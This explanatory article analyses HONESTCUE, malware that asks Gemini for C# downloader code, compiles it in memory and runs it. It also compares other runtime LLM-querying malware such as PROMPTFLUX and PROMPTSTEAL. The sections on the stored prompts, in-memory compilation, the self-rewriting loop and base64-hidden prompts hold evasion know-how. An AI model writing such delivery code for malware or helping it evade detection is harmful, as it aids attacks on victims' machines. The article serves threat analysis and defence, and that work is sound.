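# HONESTCUE, the malware that asks Google's Gemini for code while it runs

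## What is HONESTCUE, and what does a reader need to know to follow the case?

HONESTCUE is a Windows malware framework that gets part of its code from Gemini, Google's large language model, while it runs. It sends Gemini a stored request, receives C# source code, then compiles and runs that code, which downloads and starts another piece of malware. The public account comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February. The group first observed samples in September 2025 and has not linked them to any attackers it already tracked. It judged from the samples that a single person or a small team was probably behind them and was likely still at the proof-of-concept stage.

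Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) is the Google team that tracks attackers who threaten the company, its users and its customers. It analyzes malware samples and works alongside Mandiant, Google's incident-response arm. Mandiant's staff spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Because Google also operates Gemini, GTIG can study what attackers type into the model, which outside researchers can't see, and Google can shut the attackers' accounts. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of November 2025 describes an Iranian state-sponsored group that asked Gemini for help with a script and in doing so revealed the address of its control server and the script's encryption key.

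### How malware arrives in stages

Attackers usually deliver malware in stages. A small program arrives first, for example through an email attachment or a fake installer, and brings in the rest. A downloader fetches more malware from the internet, a launcher starts malware already on the disk or in memory, and a dropper installs malware carried inside its own file. The final payload is the program that arrives last and does what the attacker wants, such as stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom.

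Security companies define "dropper" slightly differently. *Classe: Trojan-Dropper*, a French-language entry in the antivirus company Kaspersky's threat encyclopedia, reserves the word for programs that carry the malware in their own code. Cisco's *Threat Type Definitions* also includes programs that download it. GTIG calls HONESTCUE a "downloader and launcher framework", which fits Kaspersky's narrower usage because the program has to download its final payload.

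Mandiant has described an ordinary downloader named EMPTYSPACE. It contacts a command-and-control server, a machine through which the attacker sends orders, and the server replies with instructions to download and run other programs. EMPTYSPACE's file contains all the code needed to carry out those orders, whereas HONESTCUE gets the equivalent code, called the second stage, from Gemini after it starts running. Gemini does not write the final payload, which is a separate program that the attacker has prepared in advance and placed on a hosting service.

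*Multi-Stage Channels* (2017), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, gives concealment as the main reason for splitting an attack into stages. ATT&CK is the standard public catalogue of attackers' techniques, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The first program can be small and do little beyond collecting basic facts about the machine. The fuller tool arrives later, typically from a server that shares nothing with the first, so a defender who finds one server has not necessarily found the other. The malware BACKSPACE, for example, checks with one server before it connects to a second, where the activity that defenders are more likely to notice takes place. Routing one step of an attack through a reputable company's service is not new either. BLACKCOFFEE reads the address of its control server from an encoded tag on Microsoft's TechNet website, and if defenders take the server down, the attackers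 edit the tag to give a new address. According to Kaspersky, attackers also use droppers because a dropper can keep an antivirus program from recognising malware it already knows.

Splitting malware into stages gives defenders more to notice, because each extra stage opens another connection or starts another program.

### How a program calls a language model

Most people use language models through a chat window, but programs use an API (application programming interface), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another and gets answers back.

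A shop might want one-line summaries of its customer reviews. Its programmer writes a short program that puts an instruction ("Summarise this review in one sentence") in front of each review and sends both to a web address run by a provider such as Google. Each request includes an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account making the request. The provider checks the key, runs the model on its own computers, charges the account and returns text, which the program puts on the shop's website. The program sends the requests itself, so nobody types anything into a chat window.

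The instruction in this example is a hard-coded prompt, meaning that the programmer stored it in the program as fixed text. Every copy of the program sends the same words, although the model's answers will vary. HONESTCUE works the same way, but unlike the shop's program, it asks the model for code and then runs it.

The wording of a prompt matters more when a program runs the model's reply than when it only displays it. A friendly greeting at the start of a review summary would make a shop's website look slightly odd, but at the start of source code it might stop the code from running. GTIG found that PROMPTFLUX, an earlier experimental program that also calls Gemini, addressed this concern by telling the model to return only the code. GTIG also wrote that HONESTCUE's use of a hard-coded prompt is not malicious in itself, and that a reader without the context would be unlikely to think the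 prompt malicious.

Unlike ordinary malware, this type depends on a key that the provider can revoke. Once that happens, every program that relies on the key stops getting answers. Attackers who want to use commercial models at scale therefore need a supply of keys, and GTIG has described a black market in stolen ones. In a 2025 conference talk, *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Alex Delamotte and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne pointed out that much malware of this type contains its keys and prompts as fixed text. Defenders can search for that text even when they cannot predict the code the model will write.

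### Detecting a file and detecting what it does

Static analysis examines a file without running it, so it can detect only what is in the file. Its simplest tool is the signature, a stored pattern that identifies known malware. The strictest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of the file, which no longer matches if even one byte changes. Looser signatures match a distinctive stretch of code, so they still work when other parts of the file change. Some static tools search more broadly, for combinations of instructions that are typical of malware in general.

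Behavioural detection identifies malware by what it does while running, such as the files it opens, the other programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. Security software can monitor this behaviour on the user's machine or in a sandbox, an isolated computer where analysts run suspicious programs.

*Synergistic Directed Execution and LLM-Driven Analysis for Zero-Day AI-Generated Malware Detection*, a 2026 paper on a detection system called CogniCrypt, has a compact way of putting the difference. *Synergistic Directed Execution and LLM-Driven Analysis for Zero-Day AI-Generated Malware Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker with a language model who can take any malware $m$ and produce a variant $m'$ such that

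$$Behavior(m) \equiv Behavior(m') \quad \text{but} \quad Syntax(m) \neq Syntax(m').$$

The variant $m'$ does the same things as $m$, but its code is written differently. A signature tests the syntax, so it can match $m$ and miss $m'$. A behavioural rule must give the same result for both, because it tests what the code does.

This is an assumption about what attackers can do, and real variants rarely fit it exactly. Two programs can achieve the same result by different steps. One downloader might save its payload to disk and run it from there, while another runs it in memory without saving a file, which is known as fileless execution. A rule triggered by a new file on the disk will catch the first program and miss the second. The CogniCrypt paper also allows for malware that behaves badly only under certain conditions, so a sandbox that doesn't meet those conditions won't record the bad behavior.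 Plenty of legitimate software also downloads and runs files, which is how most programs update themselves, so a rule broad enough to catch every downloader would flag that software too.

A good behavioural rule therefore looks for a sequence of events. One rule that MITRE ATT&CK suggests for staged malware looks for this sequence: a program connects to an outside server, receives commands or code, and then starts a second process or injects code into one, and the second process connects to an unrelated address. The rule doesn't depend on what either program contains, so rewriting them doesn't help an attacker evade it.

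HONESTCUE is difficult for static analysis mainly because the code that does the downloading isn't in the file. The file contains a request, in English, for a program that downloads things. Gemini writes the C# code in response when the malware runs, and may word the same program differently each time. GTIG thinks the design is likely meant to undermine both static analysis and network-based detection. But whatever code Gemini returns still has to contact a server, fetch the final payload and start it, and behavioural detection can look for those actions.

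### What "AI malware" can mean

News reports and company blogs use "AI malware" for at least three different things, and HONESTCUE is an example of only one of them.

Malware developers most often use AI to write code before an attack. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the example of FunkSec, a family of ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) that several researchers believe was partly written with a language model. Unit 42 found seven variants compiled within six days in January 2025 and thinks this pace suggests AI assistance. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 describes LONGSTREAM, a downloader padded with harmless-looking code that a model probably wrote as camouflage, including 32 checks of whether the computer was on daylight saving time. In all these cases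 the model generates the code before the victim receives the file, so the malware needs no API key and never contacts a model.

AI-querying malware, such as HONESTCUE, contacts a model from the victim's machine while it runs. In November 2025, GTIG reported the first families of this type that it had seen, including PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. The Russian government-backed group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine, and GTIG called this its first observation of such malware in live operations. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026), an academic paper on defences, treats GTIG's finding as an escalation from attackers using models to work faster to malware that uses a model as part of its operation.

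The escalation may not gain attackers much. In *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, the cloud security company Wiz looked at four early cases, including PROMPTSTEAL (also known as LameHug), and argued that the attackers could have generated the code on their own computers, tested it, and shipped the result. Because the malware called a model from the victim's machine instead, the code varied from run to run and seems to have failed in a number of cases, and the requests probably left logs with the AI provider. Wiz considered whether the attackers wanted to evade detection but suspected that they mostly did it for the novelty. GTIG interprets HONESTCUE's design as a way to hide from defenders, which would be a more practical reason.

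Some conventional malware borrows an AI brand. Unit 42's collection included cryptocurrency miners, programs that secretly use a victim's computer to earn digital money. Their only connection with AI was the word "ChatGPT" in the file name. That name can be very effective bait, but the program would run the same way under any other name.

Most cases can be distinguished by whether the program sends a request to a language model after it starts running on the victim's machine. HONESTCUE does, but FunkSec and the mislabelled miners do not. A single program can still fit more than one category. PROMPTSTEAL used AI as a lure by posing as an image generator, and it also queried a model in the background. Someone who writes malware that queries a model could also use a chatbot to help write the rest of it.

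Unit 42 gathered 405 samples under a deliberately broad definition of AI malware that covered all three uses, and concluded that AI changes how malware authors produce code, not how the code executes. This is clearly true of FunkSec, whose finished file runs like any other ransomware, but only partly true of HONESTCUE. The C# code from Gemini runs like any other C# code, but HONESTCUE must first request it from Google and wait for the response.

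## What did Google report about HONESTCUE, and how firm is the evidence?

Google's account of HONESTCUE consists of four paragraphs, a diagram and three sample prompts in a long report that is mostly about other things. Its description of how the malware gets and runs its code comes from examining the samples, and there is little reason to doubt it. Google's conclusions about who wrote HONESTCUE, and how close they were to using it, are inferred from a handful of clues. These conclusions are reasonable, but most of the clues have more than one explanation.

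### A small part of a report about state hackers

The February report covers the last quarter of 2025. It opens with model extraction, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability. Much of the rest is about government-backed groups, mainly from China, Iran and North Korea, that used Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix their code. HONESTCUE appears in a later section on malware experiments, alongside COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange.

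GTIG treated HONESTCUE as an early indicator of what attackers might do later. It had not yet seen government hackers or propaganda operations gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI, or the malware experiments transform the threat landscape. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist (2026), put this kind of malware fourth among the report's five topics and described it as "experimenting" with Gemini's API. CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle* included Hultquist's comments on the report but did not mention HONESTCUE.

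In SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, called the report "poorly orchestrated PR" for Google's AI. He objected to sensational conclusions about what AI can do for hackers, a criticism that doesn't fit the HONESTCUE passage well. But Google sells both Gemini and threat intelligence, so its evidence deserves a close look.

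### The VirusTotal evidence

GTIG did not link HONESTCUE to any group it already tracked, but one of those groups could still have written it, since new malware may share nothing with a group's earlier work. GTIG's attribution is much firmer for COINBAIT. It had "high confidence" that some of the COINBAIT activity overlapped with a financially motivated group it already tracked, because the two shared infrastructure and web domains.

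GTIG's main evidence for a single author or small group comes from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many malware scanners. Google acquired the service in 2012, according to a VirusTotal product brief (2021).

Malware authors can upload a draft to VirusTotal, see which scanners flag it, change a few lines and try again. But VirusTotal's public community can see the scan reports, and paying customers may get the files themselves, according to VirusTotal's *How it works*. A malware author who tests there therefore risks giving the draft to the companies whose products it has to get past.

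GTIG found small, step-by-step changes across many HONESTCUE samples. It also found a single VirusTotal submitter, who it thought might have been testing whether antivirus software would detect the malware. Either fact alone would be weak evidence. The submitter could be a researcher or security company that collects malware, and the small changes could come from a tool that generates variants or from several people editing the same code.

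The two facts are more convincing together. A collector would usually have only the versions in circulation, and a victim's IT department would probably have just one. Someone with a long series of drafts, each slightly different from the last, most likely wrote them or works with whoever did.

A single submitter isn't necessarily a single person, because several people can share an account and one person can open several. According to VirusTotal's *File submissions* documentation, the service records an upload's date, country and city, the interface through which it arrived, and a coded key for the source, which doesn't reveal a name. GTIG's wording, "a singular actor or small group", allows for this uncertainty.

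The submitter might have been a security researcher testing whether the idea worked, or a company's internal team testing its own defences. Either could have left much the same trail of uploads as a criminal or a spy. GTIG called the developer an adversary and a threat actor but published no evidence about motive.

The single submitter is also weak evidence that HONESTCUE had barely spread beyond its author. VirusTotal counts how many different sources have submitted each file, and malware that reaches many people tends to be uploaded by victims and their security teams. The evidence is weak because many victims never upload anything.

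### The Discord evidence

GTIG saw HONESTCUE's developer host final payloads on content delivery networks (CDNs), sets of servers designed for fast downloads, such as the one used by the chat service Discord. Discord stores files that users post on its CDN, and a program can download them through a link. GTIG took the use of Discord to test delivery as a sign of "limited technical sophistication", presumably because a better-equipped attacker would have set up their own servers.

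This seems to me a weaker inference than the one from VirusTotal.

Discord is free and many networks allow traffic to it, so it would appeal to skilled attackers too. GTIG made a similar point about COINBAIT in the same report, saying that hosting content on a trusted service improves an attacker's chances of getting past network filters. People also tend to test with whatever is cheap and available, so a test setup may be weak evidence of what its owner could build.

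GTIG's other clue is "the submission of Discord Bots", programs that operate a Discord account automatically. This probably means that the same submitter uploaded some bots to VirusTotal, but GTIG did not describe what the bots did. Discord bots are a common hobby project, which would fit a developer of modest skill. Attackers also use them to send commands to infected machines, and if these bots were built for that, the developer was further along than the rest of the evidence suggests.

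GTIG credited the developer with "a modicum of technical expertise". It also cited HONESTCUE's clear and consistent architecture as a further reason to suspect a single author or small group. Clean design is a less reliable clue than it used to be, because a chatbot can give a beginner's program a tidy structure and make several people's code look alike.

The evidence that HONESTCUE is a proof of concept is stronger. One of the three published prompts asks Gemini only for a program that prints a greeting, which is hard to explain as anything except a test. The steady revisions also suggest a proof of concept. The main uncertainty is what the final payloads on Discord were, because GTIG did not identify them. If they were harmless test files, HONESTCUE was still an experiment, but if they were working password stealers, it may have been nearly ready to use.

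### What Google left out

Several basic facts are missing from the February account:

- GTIG wrote of "many samples" but gave no number, so readers can't tell whether the pattern of small changes comes from ten files or several hundred.
- It named no victims, and it did not state that there were none. It had been more definite about PROMPTFLUX, the earlier Gemini-querying program, which GTIG judged in November 2025 to be unable to compromise a victim's device or network in its current state.
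- It did not name the version of Gemini that HONESTCUE called. Versions differ in how well they write code and in what they refuse to write.
- It did not explain where the API key came from. The developer might have registered for one, bought one or stolen one, and a registered key could help Google find its owner.
- It gave no figure for how often Gemini returned code that compiled and ran. Wiz's finding that generated code seems to have failed in several earlier cases makes this a serious gap.

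Google may well know some of the answers, because HONESTCUE's requests go through its own API. It could have withheld them to protect an investigation, or its analysts may have worked only from the files. GTIG did not say which. It also did not explain why its November 2025 table of AI malware detected that year omitted HONESTCUE, although it had seen the first samples in September.

The February report also doesn't make clear whether Google cut off HONESTCUE's access to Gemini. Most of its other topics come with a paragraph on mitigations or a sentence about disabling the attackers' accounts, but the HONESTCUE passage has neither. Google may still have disabled the accounts or projects involved, since the introduction describes this as its general practice.

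Outsiders can check part of Google's account. GTIG published indicators of compromise (technical traces such as file hashes and server addresses) in a collection that is free to registered users of its threat intelligence service. A researcher with paid VirusTotal premium access can use a sample's hash to look up the file's submission records and check the claim about a single submitter.

### How the press reported it

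GTIG did not attribute HONESTCUE to any government, but people who read about it in the news could easily have thought it did. Most headlines were about state hackers, the report's main subject, and HONESTCUE appeared further down in the articles.

The text under such headlines was sometimes accurate. In The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, Jonathan Greig reported that Google had not linked the malware to any known activity, and quoted the VirusTotal evidence. SC Media's *Google Gemini weaponized in state-sponsored attacks* described several North Korean, Chinese and Iranian groups and then introduced HONESTCUE without saying who was behind it, although it did label another group, UNC6418, as unattributed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* also did not mention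 the lack of attribution for HONESTCUE.

In Tom's Hardware's *Google reports that state hackers from China, Russia and Iran are using*, Jon Martindale correctly called HONESTCUE a proof of concept, but soon afterwards his careless reference to "these attempts, and others by state actors" also made it sound like a state project. UC Today's *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google’s AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant* instead presented HONESTCUE as the work of cybercriminals. GTIG hadn't made either claim.

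Other articles made the malware sound more active than the evidence supports. SiliconANGLE used HONESTCUE as an example under its headline about "live cyberattacks" and omitted GTIG's judgement that the malware was probably a proof of concept. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* included that judgement but said that HONESTCUE "infects target systems", although GTIG had reported no infections.

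### The mix-up in Google's May report

Google's May 2026 report contradicts its February account of what HONESTCUE asks Gemini for. In February, GTIG described requests for C# code that downloads another program. In May, while reviewing malware it had covered before, GTIG wrote that HONESTCUE asks for "specific VBScript obfuscation and evasion techniques" so that it can modify itself. VBScript is a Windows scripting language, and obfuscation means making code hard to read or recognise.

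The May description fits PROMPTFLUX, a VBScript program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code. GTIG used almost the same sentence about PROMPTFLUX in November 2025. The most likely explanation is that someone attached the old sentence to the wrong name while condensing the earlier reports.

GTIG presented the description as a reminder of "prior reports" and announced no new samples, though HONESTCUE might conceivably have gained a VBScript version by May. A table just above the sentence distinguishes the two programs, listing "Dynamic Modification" for PROMPTFLUX and "Evasion Payload Generation" for HONESTCUE.

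The February account is more reliable than the May sentence because GTIG wrote it specifically about HONESTCUE and published prompts that specify C#. In a direct comparison, GTIG also explained that HONESTCUE, unlike PROMPTFLUX, does not use the model to update itself. A defender who relied on the May sentence would search for a script that rewrites itself and could overlook a program that compiles C# in memory.

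## How does HONESTCUE turn a stored prompt into running code?

HONESTCUE gets from a stored prompt to running malware in five steps:

1. It sends the prompt to Gemini through the API.
2. Gemini returns source code in C#, a programming language from Microsoft.
3. HONESTCUE passes the source code to CSharpCodeProvider, a Microsoft component that compiles it.
4. HONESTCUE starts the compiled program, which is the second stage.
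5. The second stage downloads the final payload and starts it.

C# source code is text that a compiler has to translate into a program before a computer can run it. Microsoft's *CSharpCodeProvider Class* describes CSharpCodeProvider as a component that lets other programs use the C# compiler. It belongs to .NET, Microsoft's system for building and running software, and its compile functions work only on the older branch, the .NET Framework. This restriction is little obstacle to malware, because the .NET Framework comes with Windows.

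Compiling code this way has a legitimate use, which is to let a program load a new module without restarting. Victor and Fernandez, two analysts at the security company Trend Micro, explain this in *Abuse of .NET features for compiling malicious programs*. They also found a version of the password-stealing malware LokiBot, disguised as a game launcher, that put a file of C# source code and a small program on the victim's disk. The small program compiled the source with CSharpCodeProvider and ran the result. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), the ATT&CK entry on compiling malware after delivery, lists a closer precedent, in which the hacking group Gamaredon used CSharpCodeProvider to compile a downloader on the infected machine. HONESTCUE does the same with code that a language model has just written.

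### The three published prompts

Google Threat Intelligence Group published three of HONESTCUE's prompts. The simplest asks for a program that prints a one-line greeting. The program is harmless, but if the greeting appeared, the developer would know that everything up to the download worked: the API key, the connection to Gemini, the compiler and the code that starts the compiled program.

The other two prompts are for downloaders, which fetch data from a web address and run it. One downloader saves the data to a temporary file and runs that file. The other loads the data into memory and runs it there, without writing any files. The in-memory version is stealthier but works only if the final payload is itself a .NET program. The temporary-file version can also run other kinds of Windows program.

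All three prompts specify the name of the program's main block of code and the function where it should begin. These have to be fixed in advance because HONESTCUE must start code that did not exist when the malware was written.

The downloader prompts go further and name the .NET functions to use for each step. Someone who can specify that much could probably have written the few lines of code themselves. So the malware's author doesn't seem to have used Gemini to make up for a lack of skill, unless a chatbot also wrote the prompts.

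The author seems to have tested the connection, then built a working downloader, and then changed it to leave fewer traces. This would fit the incremental changes that GTIG found across the samples. But GTIG did not date the prompts and may not have printed them in the order the author wrote them. The author may also have kept both downloaders for different payloads.

Neither downloader prompt, as published, contains a web address. One refers only to "the URL", and the other has empty quotation marks where the address should be. GTIG may have removed it, or HONESTCUE may insert it before sending the request. Gemini has no information about where the payload is hosted, so the attacker must supply the address, most likely inside the HONESTCUE file.

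### Which part comes from where

| Source | What it supplies | What that part does |
|---|---|---|
| The original HONESTCUE file | The stored prompt, the code that sends it to Gemini, and the code that has the reply compiled and run | Directs the whole sequence |
| Gemini | C# source code for the second stage | Downloads the final payload and starts it |
| Windows | The .NET Framework, including the C# compiler | Turns the source code into a program |
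| The attacker's hosting, in some cases Discord's content delivery network | The final payload | Unknown, because GTIG did not identify the payloads |

SiliconANGLE wrote that this approach lets attackers shift logic outside the malware's file. That is true of the code that downloads the final payload, but the file still contains malicious logic. It holds an English description of what that code must do, along with the instructions to fetch the code from the internet and run it without anyone checking it. Some legitimate AI coding tools also run code that a model has just written, so this design alone doesn't prove bad intent, but HONESTCUE uses it to get the final payload onto the machine.

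Gemini generates only a short delivery program and never receives the final payload, so the phrase "AI-generated malware" overstates its contribution. The same program could fetch a legitimate software update if the address pointed to one, which is partly why Gemini might generate it.

### Does it leave anything on the disk?

GTIG wrote that HONESTCUE's method of compiling and running code in memory "leaves no payload artifacts on the disk". An artifact is a trace that an investigator could find later. Whether this is true depends on which prompt HONESTCUE used and whether "payload" means the second stage or the final payload.

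According to the published prompts, the temporary-file version saves the final payload to disk and runs it from there, with no instruction to delete the file afterwards. GTIG's statement therefore can't apply to that version. It does fit the in-memory version, if Gemini follows the instructions and the final payload doesn't write files of its own.

Microsoft's *CompilerParameters Class*, which documents the compiler's settings, appears at first to support GTIG's account of the second stage. It describes a setting for producing a compiled program that is "written to memory rather than disk".

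Microsoft has also published the .NET Framework's source code, which shows that files exist on the disk for a short time during compilation even when the in-memory setting is on. *CodeCompiler.cs* contains a general class that compilers for particular languages can build on. When this class receives source code as text, it writes the text to a temporary file, creates an output file and starts the compiler as a separate program, which fills the output file with the compiled code. If the in-memory setting is on, the framework then reads the output file back, loads the program from memory and deletes the temporary files.

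Security researcher Didier Stevens (2019) saw the same pattern when he compiled C# through PowerShell, the Windows command tool. The source code and the compiled program both appeared in the user's temporary folder, and Windows removed them when the command finished. A program can also keep such files, according to Microsoft's *CompilerParameters.TempFiles Property*.

GTIG published neither HONESTCUE's compiler settings nor a record of the files it creates, but HONESTCUE very probably creates these temporary files, since it uses the standard Windows component in the ordinary way. The third prompt's instruction not to write files doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the program that Gemini writes, which can't start until the compiler has finished.

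GTIG's statement is therefore defensible for the in-memory version if "leaves" means "leaves behind". However, the source code is temporarily written to disk, and security software that records new files as they appear may catch it before Windows deletes it.

GTIG used the word "fileless" only for HONESTCUE's secondary stage. HONESTCUE itself is a file, and GTIG learned about it by examining samples. Some press coverage overstated the claim, with ITPro writing that HONESTCUE infects systems without leaving telltale artifacts on the victim's disk.

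### What changes from one run to the next

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so Gemini may answer the same prompt with different code each time. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of C++ programs, notes that repeating a prompt can produce programs with different structures, and gives this as a reason to test several answers from each model instead of one.

The differences can be superficial. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 with its temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, set to zero. The model still produced between 6 and 11 distinct versions of the code in each experiment. All of them worked correctly and differed only in details such as variable names, comments and code organisation.

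Programs written by the same model also tend to resemble each other. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) scored the similarity of programs written for the same tasks. In C++, pairs from the same model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.55 for pairs from different models.

None of these studies used HONESTCUE's prompts, which probably leave less room for variety than most programming tasks. The malware's author fixed the name of the main block, the starting point, the order of the steps and the .NET functions to use. Gemini can still choose variable names, add comments or handle errors differently. The compiler removes some of that variety by discarding comments and spacing.

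The second stage does the same thing as long as the prompt stays the same. A copy of HONESTCUE with the in-memory prompt should get an in-memory downloader every time, even if Gemini writes the code differently. To change what the second stage does, the malware's developer has to change the prompt, as the three published examples show.

### New ways to fail

An ordinary downloader fails if it can't reach its server or if someone has removed the payload. HONESTCUE can fail in both ways and several others.

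HONESTCUE has to reach Gemini's API before it can do anything else, so a company network that blocks the API would stop it even if Discord remained available.

HONESTCUE also needs an API key that Google has not revoked. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that the operators of PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that also uses Gemini, can send it replacement keys from their control server. GTIG has not described a similar feature in HONESTCUE.

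If HONESTCUE requests a specific model version, retiring that version could have the same effect as revoking the key. PROMPTFLUX avoids this by requesting the latest version, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). GTIG did not report how HONESTCUE chooses a model.

Gemini might also refuse, and the compiler would reject the refusal text because it isn't valid C#. HONESTCUE has only its stored prompt, so it can't rephrase the request as a person could.

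Even when Gemini answers the prompt, the code it returns may not compile. *ORCAGen* (2026), a paper on using language models to build decoys against malware, reports that models often return incomplete projects or code that doesn't compile when the prompt lacks detailed guidance. HONESTCUE's prompts are quite detailed and ask for a single short program, so such failures are probably less common than in *ORCAGen*'s more complex tasks.

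Stray text around the code could also cause problems, because none of the three published prompts includes PROMPTFLUX's instruction to return only code. HONESTCUE may remove such text before compiling, or its author may have found that some runs failed.

A bad answer from Gemini spoils one attempt on one machine, and the next attempt may succeed. A revoked key is a bigger problem for the attacker because it disables every copy of HONESTCUE that depends on it, and the attacker may not be able to reach those machines again to replace the key.

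### What does the author gain?

HONESTCUE could have kept its second stage out of the original file without Gemini, by downloading finished C# code from a server. Attackers were doing this well before HONESTCUE. MITRE lists MuddyWater, a hacking group that compiled C# code after downloading it, and FoggyWeb, a backdoor that compiles source code its operators send to it.

Code tested in advance would also have been more reliable, as Wiz argued about earlier AI-querying malware. Hosting that code on a server would have given the attacker more control, because replacing the file there would have changed the second stage everywhere, whereas changing HONESTCUE's hard-coded prompt requires distributing a new file. Even with Gemini, the attacker still needs somewhere to host the final payload.

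Using Gemini gives the attacker some advantages. The malware requests code from Google, which many networks trust, rather than from an unfamiliar server that defenders could block or seize. The code also varies without any work by the attacker, although an attacker could get similar variety by generating many versions in advance and putting them on a server. If an investigator finds the file after Google has revoked the key, the exact second stage may be impossible to recover.

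That last advantage is weaker than it looks, because the prompt is still in the file. An investigator can extract it and read in plain English what the missing program was supposed to do, which is often easier than working it out from compiled code.

The added risk that the second stage fails would probably outweigh these benefits for a criminal who wanted to infect many machines, but it would matter much less to a developer testing whether the technique worked or whether antivirus products would notice it.

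## How does HONESTCUE compare with the other AI-querying malware Google has named?

In November 2025, three months before it described HONESTCUE, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a table of five malware families with "novel AI capabilities". It analysed a sixth, PROMPTSPY, in May 2026. Like HONESTCUE, five of the six use a language model while they run. Investigators have documented only two of those five, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, in attacks on real targets, and both use a model for fairly modest tasks. No one has reported that PROMPTFLUX, the most ambitious of the group, got past testing.

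### PROMPTFLUX, the malware meant to rewrite itself

GTIG found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. It is a VBScript dropper that runs a decoy installer to hide its activity, and it tries to spread by copying itself to removable drives and shared network folders. GTIG did not attribute it to anyone, but file names such as "crypted_ScreenRec_webinstall" reminded its analysts of financially motivated criminals who target victims in any country or industry.

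PROMPTFLUX has an unusual module that its author named "Thinking Robot". The module periodically requests VBScript code from Gemini that would help the malware get past antivirus software. It uses a hard-coded key for the Gemini API and sends its requests to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, fast model. PROMPTFLUX was meant to save a rewritten copy of itself in the Windows Startup folder so that the new version would run each time the user logged in.

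The version that GTIG described most fully carries out only part of that plan. The author had disabled the function that performs the update, AttemptToUpdateSelf, by marking its lines as comments, which a computer skips. The malware still asked Gemini for code, but it only saved the replies in a log file. An author who wanted to read the replies before trusting them would probably set it up this way. GTIG also found a limit on the number of requests to Gemini, which is another sign of testing.

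A second version replaces Thinking Robot with a function named "Thinging" (probably a typing error), which prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the malware's entire source code. The prompt gives Gemini the role of an expert in VBScript obfuscation and requires each new version to contain the decoy installer, the API key and the instructions for producing the next version. GTIG called this a "recursive cycle of mutation" but did not report that any copy had completed a cycle.

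Such a cycle would be hard to keep going. Gemini would have to reproduce the key and the encoded installer without a single wrong character while changing much of the code around them. Each version is also the starting point for the next, so a mistake carries over. Suppose that every rewrite has the same probability $p$ of producing a working script, and that one rewrite's success doesn't affect another's. The chance that a copy still works after $n$ rewrites is then

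$$P(\text{still working}) = p^n.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and a rewrite every hour, that chance falls to about 29% after one day. With $p = 0.99$, it is about 79% after a day and 18% after a week. Both values of $p$ are illustrative, because GTIG published no success rate. An author could improve the odds by having the malware test each new version or keep a backup. HONESTCUE doesn't have this problem, because it never rewrites its own file.

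Both programs seem designed to evade signature-based detection, HONESTCUE by leaving the downloading code out of its file and PROMPTFLUX by changing how its code looks. Google disabled the accounts and other assets connected with PROMPTFLUX, although GTIG judged that the malware, as it stood, could not compromise a device.

### PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian spies sent to Ukrainian officials

The first public account of PROMPTSTEAL was *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software*, a notice dated 17 July 2025 from CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team. CERT-UA calls the malware LAMEHUG, while GTIG, which had identified it in June, calls it PROMPTSTEAL.

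CERT-UA belongs to a government agency, the State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP). SSSCIP's English summary, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), describes how the malware arrived. The attackers took over an email account and used it to write to government bodies, posing as a ministry representative. They attached a ZIP archive named to look like a PDF document. It contained the malware, a Python program packaged to run as an ordinary Windows application. The attackers also broke into legitimate machines and used them as control servers.

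The Hacker News (2025) listed three variants. One was named after the Ukrainian word for "attachment", one posed as an "uncensored" AI image generator, and the third was a Python script called image.py. According to GTIG, the image generator guided the user through making pictures.

PROMPTSTEAL queried Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud. It reached the model through the API of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models from many developers, and GTIG thinks it probably used stolen API tokens. Unlike with HONESTCUE, Google had no API key to revoke, because it doesn't run the model or the platform.

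GTIG published two of PROMPTSTEAL's prompts. In one, the malware requests a single line of Windows commands that create a folder and save a text file there listing the computer's hardware, running programs and services, network details and information about the organisation's domain (the system that manages users and machines). In the other, it requests a command that copies Office, PDF and text files from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into the same place. In both, it instructs the model to return only commands. PROMPTSTEAL runs the model's output without checking it, then sends the collected material to the attackers' server.

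Wiz noticed that the malware encodes its requests in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. This would hide the English from a scanner looking for suspicious phrases, but a language model can still read the requests.

Like HONESTCUE, PROMPTSTEAL stores fixed prompts and runs the model's replies. Its prompts specify the name of a folder, much as HONESTCUE's specify the name of the main block of code. Neither program gives the model any information about the victim, at least in the prompts that GTIG published.

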